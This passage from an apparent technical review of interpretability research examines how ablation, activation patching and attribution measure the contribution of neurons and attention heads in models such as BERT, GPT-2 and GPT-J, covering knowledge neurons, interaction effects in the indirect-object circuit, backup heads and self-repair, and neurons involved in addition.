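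The curve's fall at the end further weakens the claim. As in the earlier example, where the cumulative share rose to 125%, the top neurons can match the net effect before any opposing neurons are added, so the remaining 96% may still affect the result.

Top-k selection treats neurons as independent, but Vig and colleagues called them synergistic, because the single effects in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3. The no-interaction condition in their appendix requires a mediator's effect to be the same under either version of the sentence, not that neurons act independently. They used it to explain why direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total for attention heads. They also selected attention heads greedily, rescoring the remaining heads after each choice, but this was too slow for neurons.

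Much of the apparent synergy could come from the ratio measure. A total effect of 112.3 means that the odds of the anti-stereotypical pronoun rose by a factor of 113.3, a change of 4.73 in the logit difference. Suppose 9,984 neurons each supplied an equal part of this change without interacting. Each alone would raise the odds by about 0.047%, and the single effects would sum to about 4.7, close to the reported 4.0. The joint effect would still be 112.3, because small multiplications compound. The match is looser in other models (in GPT-2 Large the sum was 2.1, while the same calculation gives 4.6), and averaging over prompts makes the comparison less exact, so the neurons may also interact. Later measurements on this task test for such interactions. Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on different sentences, and there the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25. Compounding matters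 little at that size, and the summed effects of the heads came within about 11% of the joint effect in every model.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ____". The search covered MLP neurons in the usual sense, 3,072 in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in all.

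"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron by applying integrated gradients to the probability of the right answer, with 20 steps starting from an activation of zero. For each prompt, it kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. It then compared differently worded prompts for the same fact, about nine per fact on average, and kept the neurons shared by most of the prompts. This step was meant to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording or grammar.

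The sharing threshold started at 70% of prompts. For each relation, such as "capital of", Dai and colleagues raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact fell between 2 and 5. The final average was 4.13. This number is small because they chose a small target range. The same procedure could have returned 40 to 50 neurons per fact if they had aimed for that, so the count doesn't show how many neurons a fact involves.

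The neurons differed between facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation as its score, even facts with different relations shared 1.92. Attribution therefore found neurons much more specific to particular facts than activation did.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%. This is a notable effect for four neurons out of 36,864, but the changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 50% would still have about 35%. Dai and colleagues reported no ablation of whole layers, so we don't know what share of the layers' effect these neurons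 explain. We also can't tell from this result whether a fact is spread over many neurons or is also supplied by other parts of the model.

They also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output weights to zero, which removes their contributions on every input. They then compared perplexity on the erased relation with perplexity on the others.

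| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

The effects were fairly specific, but "erasing" overstates them. For citizenship, the edit raised BERT's perplexity from 28 to 38.3, which lowered the typical probability of the right answer from 3.6% to 2.6%. That was still better than its perplexity of 143.6 on the other relations before the edit. Citizenship was the relation BERT predicted best, and the edit damaged it least. The large relative increases for birthplace and occupation started from perplexities in the thousands, where BERT already gave the right answer very little probability.

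In another test, Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by changing the output weights of about four knowledge neurons, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons are useful places to intervene. It is weaker evidence that they stored the old fact, because the edit pushes the model strongly towards the new answer whenever the neuron is active, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons may be inactive on the prompt, so equally active neurons without high attribution scores would have made a stricter control.

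### Grammar, word patterns and a failed replication

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same selection rule to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. In BERT, the rule selected one neuron for the plural and another for the singular. It selected the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those".

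Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but is more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons reflect how often words occur together more than a grammatical rule. Because the method found similar numbers of neurons for facts and grammar, in the same upper layers, they argued that it finds patterns of word use in both cases, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

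The similar numbers are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since the selection rule is designed to select 2 to 5 neurons in either case. The result for "scattered" is stronger, but it concerns grammar and applies to facts only by analogy. The experiment does show that finding a few high-scoring neurons for a fact is not evidence of a special store of facts, because the method also finds a few for grammatical agreement.

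Niu and colleagues also found that zeroing the neurons changed which word the model preferred in only 2.0% to 5.2% of predictions across four sets of determiner tests. They cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended change of fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These figures are compatible with the 29% average fall in probability that Dai and colleagues measured, because an answer that falls from 50% to 35% is still the top prediction if the next most likely answer has 20%. Niu and colleagues infer that the rest of the model determines the final prediction, which is consistent with much of the probability remaining after suppression.

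Researchers kept using the method after this objection. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) treats the activity of these neurons as a sign that a model is recalling a fact, and assumes that the same neurons express a given relation in every context. If Niu and colleagues are right about word patterns, these neurons could be active even when the model isn't recalling a fact. *GKnow* (2026) uses the attribution formula to study gender, and compares the 100 highest-scoring neurons across different parts of its dataset.

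*Darkness Visible* (2026) is a more direct challenge. It repeated the attribution on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as routing neurons, which control what signals reach the output. About 0.18 would be expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers differed (Paris and Jupiter, for example). Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons push the model towards function words, such as "the" and "of", and that attention supplies the facts.

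That rise is hard to reconcile with the scores, since a positive score predicts a fall. If all 20 scores were positive, removing the neurons together could raise the probability only if the estimates were wrong or the neurons interacted. The retest took 20 neurons for each prompt from one layer, whereas Dai and colleagues originally searched all layers and kept about four that recurred across different wordings. In BERT, neurons shared by unrelated facts were rare. The retest is good evidence against treating high attribution as a sign of storage, but it doesn't show that the neurons in BERT are routing neurons.

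### Searching for neurons jointly

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, returned to the professions prompts with a method that scores neurons together. Their units are coordinates of each MLP layer's output, after the output projection, so GPT-2 small has 768 per layer and 9,216 in all. The search gives each coordinate a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1 and replaces its value with a mixture:

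(1 − mᵢ) · hᵢ + mᵢ · hᵢ′

Here hᵢ is the value the model would otherwise compute and hᵢ′ is the value from the changed prompt. A mask of 0 leaves the coordinate alone and a mask of 1 patches it fully. With ℓ as the average effect on the pronoun ratio, the search uses gradient descent to minimise

1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term falls as the effect grows. The second increases with each coordinate the search patches. The third is largest when a mask is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes each mask towards one of those two values. All masks start at 0.5. The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ increase during the search, which stops once the number of masks above 0.5 falls within a chosen limit.

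This can detect groups that single scores miss, because the gradient for each mask depends on how far the search has already patched the others. In the earlier example, two neurons feed an output min(1, a + b), and removing either one alone has no effect. When both are half removed, their sum is exactly 1 and removing any more of either lowers the output, so the gradient points toward removing both.

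Yan and colleagues compared the joint search with top-k selection and with the best of 1,000 random sets. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small. The last two columns show each effect ℓ as a change in the logit difference, ln(1 + ℓ), divided by 4.73. The divisor is the change that corresponds to the total effect of 112.3 measured by Vig and colleagues.

| Coordinates allowed | Best random set | Top-k | Joint search | Top-k, share in logits | Joint search, share in logits |
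|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 (2.5%) | 0.34 | 30.2 | 47.5 | 73% | 82% |
| 460 (5%) | 0.56 | 84.7 | 146.4 | 94% | 106% |
| 921 (10%) | 1.54 | 127.3 | 1,320 | 103% | 152% |
| 1,382 (15%) | 2.87 | 140.8 | 8,655 | 105% | 192% |

The shares are approximate because they use the logarithm of an average and a denominator from an experiment that patched a different set of units. They still give a rough estimate of how much of the gap came from poor selection. With 230 coordinates, top-k selection reached an effect of 30.2, leaving 82.1 of the total unexplained. The joint search recovered 17.3 of that, or 21% (34% when measured in logits). Poor selection therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the shortfall at this size. The share would be larger if a better set exists, since gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best one.

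The results vary between models. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, top-k selection did slightly better than the joint search at 2.5%, with an effect of 14.9 against 11.8. In GPT-2 Medium, top-k selection reached 61.6 and the joint search reached 1,312, more than eleven times the total effect of 116.0 that Vig and colleagues had measured in that model.

Patching a subset of coordinates can produce an effect larger than the total without showing extra mediation. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes all the coordinates, including those that lower the pronoun ratio. A search that maximises the ratio can patch only the coordinates that raise it and leave the opposing ones at their original values, which creates a combination of activations that neither prompt produces. Yan and colleagues report that about half the units in every model they tested raised the measure and half lowered it,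 so a search has many opposing units to leave out. At a 5% limit in GPT-2 Medium, the reported effect was 68 million. A ratio can get this large while both pronouns become improbable, so the figure may partly reflect a model pushed far outside its normal operation. To find the coordinates that carry the original effect, a search would need to reward sets that match the output for "man" and penalise those that overshoot it.

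At the 5% limit in GPT-2 Medium, the joint search chose more coordinates from the first layer, while top-k selection chose more from later layers. Because the jointly chosen set overshoots by so much, its location shows where patching can move the ratio most, which is not necessarily where the model normally computes it. Yan and colleagues also define the search objective and the reported score on the same dataset, and a search that adjusts thousands of masks together has more freedom to fit that dataset than a ranking of single effects.

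The selection method mattered much less for attention heads. Using 10% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the effect on sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to was 0.108 for top-k selection, 0.109 for the joint search and 0.111 for greedy selection. This agrees with Vig and colleagues' finding that the effects of heads are nearly additive.

To test factual recall, Yan and colleagues used 200 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of incomplete statements such as "The Space Needle lies in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the word embeddings, copied the resulting activations into the clean run and looked for the coordinates that did the most damage. In GPT-2 small, top-k selection missed sets of the same size that did more damage. At the 2.5% limit it scored 27.5, compared with 756 for the joint search. At 10% it scored 108, while even the best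 random set scored 239.

We can't calculate how much of the recall effect it missed, because Yan and colleagues define the measure as a fall in probability, which can't exceed 1, yet nearly all their scores are far above that. The scores can rank the methods only if all three used the same scale. The experiment also does little to test the original claim about knowledge neurons, because even the smallest sets could contain 115 coordinates, compared with about four neurons per fact in BERT.

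## Why single effects do not add up in the indirect-object circuit

The effects of single attention heads in GPT-2 small nearly added up to their joint effect on the pronoun sentences of Vig and colleagues. They are not close to adding up on indirect-object identification, another task in the same model. Researchers have mapped the circuit for this task in unusual detail, so they can check which of its parts interact and how.

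The units in this case are attention heads rather than neurons. The mathematics holds for any set of units, including the neurons of an MLP layer, but the interaction sizes were measured on these heads and may differ for other units.

### The task and its circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the person who receives the object, and the wrong answer is "John", the name that appears twice. The output measure is the difference between the logits of the two names.

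*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) traced GPT-2 small's answer to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads detect that a name has appeared before and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to direct later heads' attention away from the repeated name. Three name movers then copy the other name to the output, while two negative name movers make that name a less likely output.

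The remaining eight heads are backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out the three name movers and looking for other heads whose effect on the logit difference then exceeded 2%. Labels such as L9H9 give a head's layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0.

### What corrupting one head measures

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, paired 1,000 of these prompts with corrupted versions that kept the wording but used new names, with no name repeated. They then worked out what a researcher measures by corrupting one component during a clean run, which means replacing its value with the one from the corrupted prompt.

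Later layers receive more than the component's output. They also receive what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and what other heads in the same layer add to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the component its bypass. The bypass and the component can each be clean (c) or corrupted (x), which gives four possible runs. Let m_cx be the output measure with a clean bypass and a corrupted component, and so on for the other three. Corrupting component M in a clean run measures

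Δ(M) = m_cc − m_cx

Restoring M in a corrupted run measures its pure indirect effect, which passes through the component alone because the bypass carries nothing from the clean prompt:

PIE(M) = m_xc − m_xx

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction between the component and its bypass:

INT(M) = m_cc − m_cx − m_xc + m_xx

and therefore

Δ(M) = PIE(M) + INT(M)

The interaction is Δ(M) − PIE(M), the numerator of necessity minus the numerator of sufficiency. It is positive for the AND gate described earlier and negative for the OR gate.

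The table gives the averages for seven heads, in logits, with each head's rank among all 144.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | Δ (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
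| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 alone raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it alone lowers the difference by only 0.294. Corrupting L9H6 alone improves the answer. Ranking heads by the effect of corrupting each one alone would place one of the three main name movers third from last.

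Ranking by the pure indirect effect misses other heads. Restoring L8H6 or L5H5 in a corrupted run does almost nothing, probably because these heads only redirect attention between names, and neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt. This ranking leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads out of the top 26. Ranking by Δ puts all nine in the top 26, but moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 to 15–128.

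These averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### What happens when several units change together

The simplest example of single effects that don't add up is a product,

y = ab, with a = b = 1

Setting a to zero lowers y from 1 to 0, and so does setting b to zero. The single effects sum to 2, but setting both to zero lowers y by only 1. This is the reverse of the earlier min(1, a + b) example, where the single effects were zero and the joint effect was 1. If a and b were the only neurons in a layer, each would have a share explained of 100%. Adding these shares would be wrong, and so would inferring from a's share that b does not matter.

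Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend the calculation to a set S of any size. A pair's cross-interaction is the part of its joint effect that the two single effects leave over:

xINT(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

In the product example this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For three units, it is the joint effect minus the three single effects and the three pairwise cross-interactions, and larger groups follow the same pattern. In general, for a group T,

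xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · Δ(R), summed over the non-empty subsets R of T

where |T| is the number of units in T. Their theorem is then

Δ(S) = Σ Δ(i) + Σ xINT(T)

where the first sum runs over the units in S and the second over every group of two or more of them. Replacing each Δ(i) with PIE(i) + INT(i) splits the joint effect into pure indirect effects, interactions with the bypass and cross-interactions. The theorem is an identity. Each cross-interaction is whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained, so the terms must sum to the joint effect for neurons as much as for heads. But a set of 26 units contains about 67 million groups of two or more, and measuring units one at a time reveals none of their cross-interactions.

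These terms can be large in the indirect-object circuit. Ablating all 144 heads, by giving each its value on the corrupted prompt, lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. Ablating only the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

The explanation lies in the other 118 heads. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, so the interaction between the two groups was −2.52. Adding this to the separate effects of 4.75 for the circuit and 1.44 for the other heads gives the total drop of 3.68, apart from rounding.

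The circuit's share explained is 129% when measured against all the heads. The other heads' share is 39% when removed first and −29% when removed last, so no single number describes their contribution.

Heads in different layers can also have cross-interactions because one head can pass a signal to a later one. Ablating either head then removes the same signal, so adding their effects counts it twice. As expected, all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head had negative cross-interactions. Neurons in one MLP layer can't pass signals to each other, so they can interact only through the nonlinear operations of later layers.

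### Why close prompts reduce interactions

Interactions also depend on how much the corruption changes. Suppose a researcher moves the component's output from its corrupted to its clean value along a straight line. The output measure changes by Δ(M) if the bypass is clean and by PIE(M) if the bypass is corrupted. These can differ only if changing the bypass changes the slope along that line, and a second derivative measures how a slope changes. Averaging the second derivatives over the region between the four runs gives

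INT(M) = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes that the corruption makes in the component's output and in the bypass, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the residual stream. The size of the interaction therefore has an upper bound:

|INT(M)| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature in the region)

The interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the bypass moves, times the greatest curvature of the rest of the network between them. It is zero if either the component or the bypass does not move, or if their effects simply add.

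In the product example, both distances and the curvature are 1, so the bound is 1, which is also the size of the interaction. Suppose the corruption instead lowers a and b from 1 to 0.9. Each single effect is now 0.1 and the joint effect is 0.19, so the interaction has size 0.01. Making the changes ten times smaller makes the single effects ten times smaller but the interaction a hundred times smaller. Two prompts that differ in one word usually produce similar activations, so single effects measured between them come closer to adding up to the joint effect.

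The rankings fit this explanation. For each task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by Δ and by PIE and correlated the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, 0.603 for gender bias, and 0.509 for the indirect-object prompts with new names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for those indirect-object prompts was 0.15. The correlations include many heads with almost no effect, whose order means little, but the table above shows that the most important heads also rank differently under the two measures.

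Using closer prompts made the rankings agree more, but partly by making the induction heads undetectable. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names within the indirect-object sentence, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919, but ranking by Δ left all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, L5H5, had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used new names.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that ranks units well in them may still fail in a trained model whose components interact.

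The interactions remain even when a component is divided into neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons each make an equal part of the change that one head made. The interaction between any two neurons is then a millionth of the interaction between two changes as large as the head's. But there are 499,500 pairs, so if the curvature is constant, their interactions add up to about half of that larger interaction. The neurons' joint effect can therefore be far from the sum of their single effects, even when each pairwise interaction is negligible.

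### Backup heads

If a backup takes over when the name movers fail, ablating the backup should have a larger effect once the name movers have been ablated. This happened for some of the eight backups. L10H2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2's went from −0.36 to +0.24, where a negative effect means that the head lowered the logit difference.

However, the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly changed, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02 in size. These three are among the four backups that behave most like name movers. All three also have negative interactions with their bypass. A negative interaction shows only that a head matters less when everything around it is clean, not which other part is responsible, so it does not establish that these heads stand in for the name movers.

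MLPs can overlap in the same way. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered performance by 0.374 logits, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the three name movers, then measuring how much the effect of each remaining head grows. By this score, a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for chance. Wang and colleagues had compiled their list by removing the same name movers, so the test shows that an automatic score can reproduce their procedure. It does not show whether the score can find backups when the primary components are unknown.

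### The Hydra effect

Backup heads are one example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the study replaced one layer's output with values from other prompts. It measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original top answer, before and after the replacement.

In the study, ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. For example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. After an ablation, late MLPs also lowered the top answer's logit less than they normally did. In the middle layers, these changes together account for the compensation of about 0.7 mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model was trained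 without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Later attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations than to late ones. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been lowering the top answer and now lowered it less.

Either response can leave a small ablation effect. If a backup becomes active only after the ablation, the ablated layer was supplying the answer in the intact model, but if later MLPs always cancel most of what the layer writes, its net contribution was already small before the ablation. Two papers from October 2026 each build on one of these possibilities.

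### Pinning the heads that could compensate

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, prevent compensation by pinning later heads at their clean values while corrupting a candidate set. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. Suppose Suzy's stone breaks a bottle that Billy's stone would otherwise have broken a moment later. Her throw makes a difference to whether the bottle breaks only if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hit it.

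Without pinning, the name movers in the indirect-object circuit scored 0.14 and the backups scored 0.74. Averaging over randomly chosen sets of pinned heads raised the name movers to 1.16 and lowered the backups to 0.60, which restored the expected order, with the name movers above the backups.

The same work also searches for sets of heads whose joint removal does the most damage. Each head has a trainable score. The search samples random sets, favouring heads with high scores, then corrupts each set and raises the scores of heads whose sets lower the output measure most. In GPT-2 small, it starts with sets of 20 heads and reduces the set size to one. Large sets can contain both a head and its backup, so corrupting them reveals the pair's joint effect even if nothing is pinned.

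The search ran on five tasks in each of three models. One measure was the share explained, with all the attention heads as the component, averaged over set sizes with more weight on small sets. With one configuration per model, the search scored 0.65, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by the exact effect of corrupting each one alone and 0.55 for Matryoshka Attribution. Choosing a configuration for each task raised the search's score to 0.67, but that figure is favourable to the search because the same score was used to choose the configurations. On average, accounting for interactions hardly improved the selection, although on Llama-3.1-8B the search beat every attribution method and took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

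Pinning did not explain even this small gain. Holding every eligible later head fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, the resulting sets were more specific to their task but explained a smaller share.

One likely reason is that pinning also blocks routes the circuit normally uses. S-inhibition heads work through the name movers, so holding the name movers at their clean values blocks most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. The final evaluation also pins nothing, so removing a set that looked important while its backups were pinned may do little damage once the backups can respond.

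### Counterweights and the size of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair does not require a backup to switch on. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons whose activations strongly influenced the verdict.

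They describe any replacement value v for a core neuron as a dose:

λ = (v − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 2) / (3 − 2) = −2, well past the false statement's dose of −1. Replacing the activation with 2.8 from another prompt also counts as ablation, but it gives a dose of 0.8 and removes little. Mean ablation was neutral on average for two name movers in GPT-2 small, but it still gave doses beyond ±1 on 8% of prompt pairs for L9H9 and 40% for L9H6.

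Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contribution of 81 later units, mostly chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", changed with the dose to the core. They fitted a straight line to each:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the line on true statements was −0.332 − 0.727λ. The neuron lowered the correct verdict's margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 with the core neutral, and raised it by 0.40 with the core reversed. In a study that only ablated the core, a later neuron would appear to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

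They also tested the indirect-object circuit, using L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Of the ten later heads that the core could reach, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover L10H7 had a slope of −0.886, about 70% of the total for the seven. The backups' slopes were at most 0.127 in magnitude.

These results support a graded response that is already present before any ablation, but they are weaker evidence that no backup switches on. The straight lines predicted the responses at intermediate doses reasonably well, but Ahmad and colleagues report that interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the test does not show that the response is linear. The points are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, and an average could rise smoothly even if a backup switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Finally, the indirect-object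 test swapped the two names, and the curvature bound predicts small interactions and nearly linear behaviour for such close pairs.

A head with a negative slope can also support the right answer. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues corrupted heads one at a time in the otherwise intact model, they found that four of the seven (L10H0, L10H2, L10H10 and L11H9) did so. If their support increases as the core weakens, other researchers would call them backups with a gradual response.

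The share that Ahmad and colleagues report for the core needs similar care. Swapping one or two neurons to their partner values removed 52.7–56.6% of the gap between the verdicts on true and false statements, but they swapped the neurons on both statements at once. With that method, a core that carried the entire verdict would reverse it and score 200%. Their figure is the sum of necessity and sufficiency as defined earlier, so the average of the two is only about 26–28%, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

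### What a small ablation effect means under each account

An invented example shows how the accounts differ. In both cases, a component writes 1.0 logit in favour of the answer and a later unit responds to it. If the later unit is a counterweight, it always subtracts 0.7 of what the component writes. If it is a backup, it adds nothing in the intact model but supplies 0.7 logit when the component fails.

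| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in the intact model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fall after ablating the component | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall after ablating the later unit | −0.7 | 0 |
| Fall after ablating both | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Ablating the component has an effect of 0.3 whether the later unit is a backup or a counterweight. If the later unit is a backup, 0.3 badly understates what the component supplies to the intact model, and the missing 0.7 appears only when both units are ablated. If it is a counterweight, 0.3 is the component's correct net effect, but understates what the component writes directly, because the later unit cancels most of it. The two cases can be distinguished by ablating the later unit in the intact model, but not by measuring the cross-interaction, which is +0.7 in both.

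A replacement value that leaves most of the original signal in place will also produce a small effect, whether or not other components compensate. A researcher can check for this by comparing the replacement value with the component's values on both prompts.

Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Heads that had been suppressing the copied answer gradually stopped doing so, as the counterweight account predicts, while backup heads contributed more.

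The study then left the retrieval heads running and removed only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly, so losing that direct input does not fully explain their response to the full ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights aligned with the core's output, but such a direct connection cannot by itself account for these backups.

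## Addition and number comparison, from whole layers to neurons

The indirect-object measurements concern attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has only 144. Two studies of arithmetic each measured both whole MLP layers and individual neurons on one task. The task was adding two numbers in one study and finding the larger of two numbers in the other.

### From 28 layers to about 700 neurons

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, mainly examines GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each MLP layer has 16,384 neurons, for a total of 458,752. The model correctly added 80.5% of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The patching experiments used only pairs that it added correctly.

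Kantamneni and Tegmark paired each sum with a corrupted one, such as the same sum with a different first number. They patched activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much this raised the logit of the clean answer. They first patched whole MLP layers, adding them in order of their individual effects. Patching 11 of the 28 layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) produced 95% of the effect of patching them all. These 11 layers contain 180,224 neurons.

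Kantamneni and Tegmark next used attribution patching to rank individual neurons. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, mean-ablated all the others and counted how many sums the model still got right. The model needed 4,587 neurons, or 1% of the total, to get 80% of the sums right. Almost three-quarters of these neurons were in the 11 layers already identified.

The last step was path patching, which lets a change reach the output directly but not through later layers. Of the 4,587 neurons, the 693 with the largest direct effects produced 80% of the direct effect of the whole set. 84% of these come after layer 18.

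The three percentages measure different things, so multiplying them to get about 61% does not give the share of the model's addition that the 693 neurons carry. The 95% is a share of a change in logits. The first 80% is a success rate with nearly all other neurons ablated, and the second is a share of direct effects only. The 693 neurons are also mostly in the late layers that write the answer, so studying them reveals little about the earlier layers that compute it.

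None of these experiments ablated a handful of top neurons and left the rest intact. If the 693 neurons contributed equally and their direct effects were additive, each would supply about 0.115% of the direct effect of the 4,587 neurons, and ablating 20 would remove 2.3%. If the full direct effect were 8 logits, the right answer would lose 0.18 logits. Removing half of the direct effect would require ablating about 433 neurons.

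The real contributions are surely unequal, and the top 20 neurons must supply at least 2.3% of the effect because the ranking puts the largest contributions first. The 3,894 neurons outside the 693 supply 20% of the effect, an average of 0.005% each. Each neuron ranked from 21st to 693rd must supply at least that much, or about 3.5% in total, which leaves at most about 77% for the top 20. So we can infer very little about the first 20 neurons' share from the fact that 693 neurons produce 80% of an effect.

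### Why adding two numbers can take many neurons

GPT-J's representation of numbers helps explain why so many neurons take part in such a simple calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe the residual stream at the token for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into a vector of 4,096. The first value simply grows with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that takes T steps to go round. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, while the circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A position that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix.

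Patching in this nine-value description of the first number raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, about 86% of the maximum increase of 8.34 from patching in the model's actual vector. Removing only the directions the description uses did roughly as much damage as removing the whole vector. At this point in the network, a few directions account for most of the effect, even though thousands of neurons take part later.

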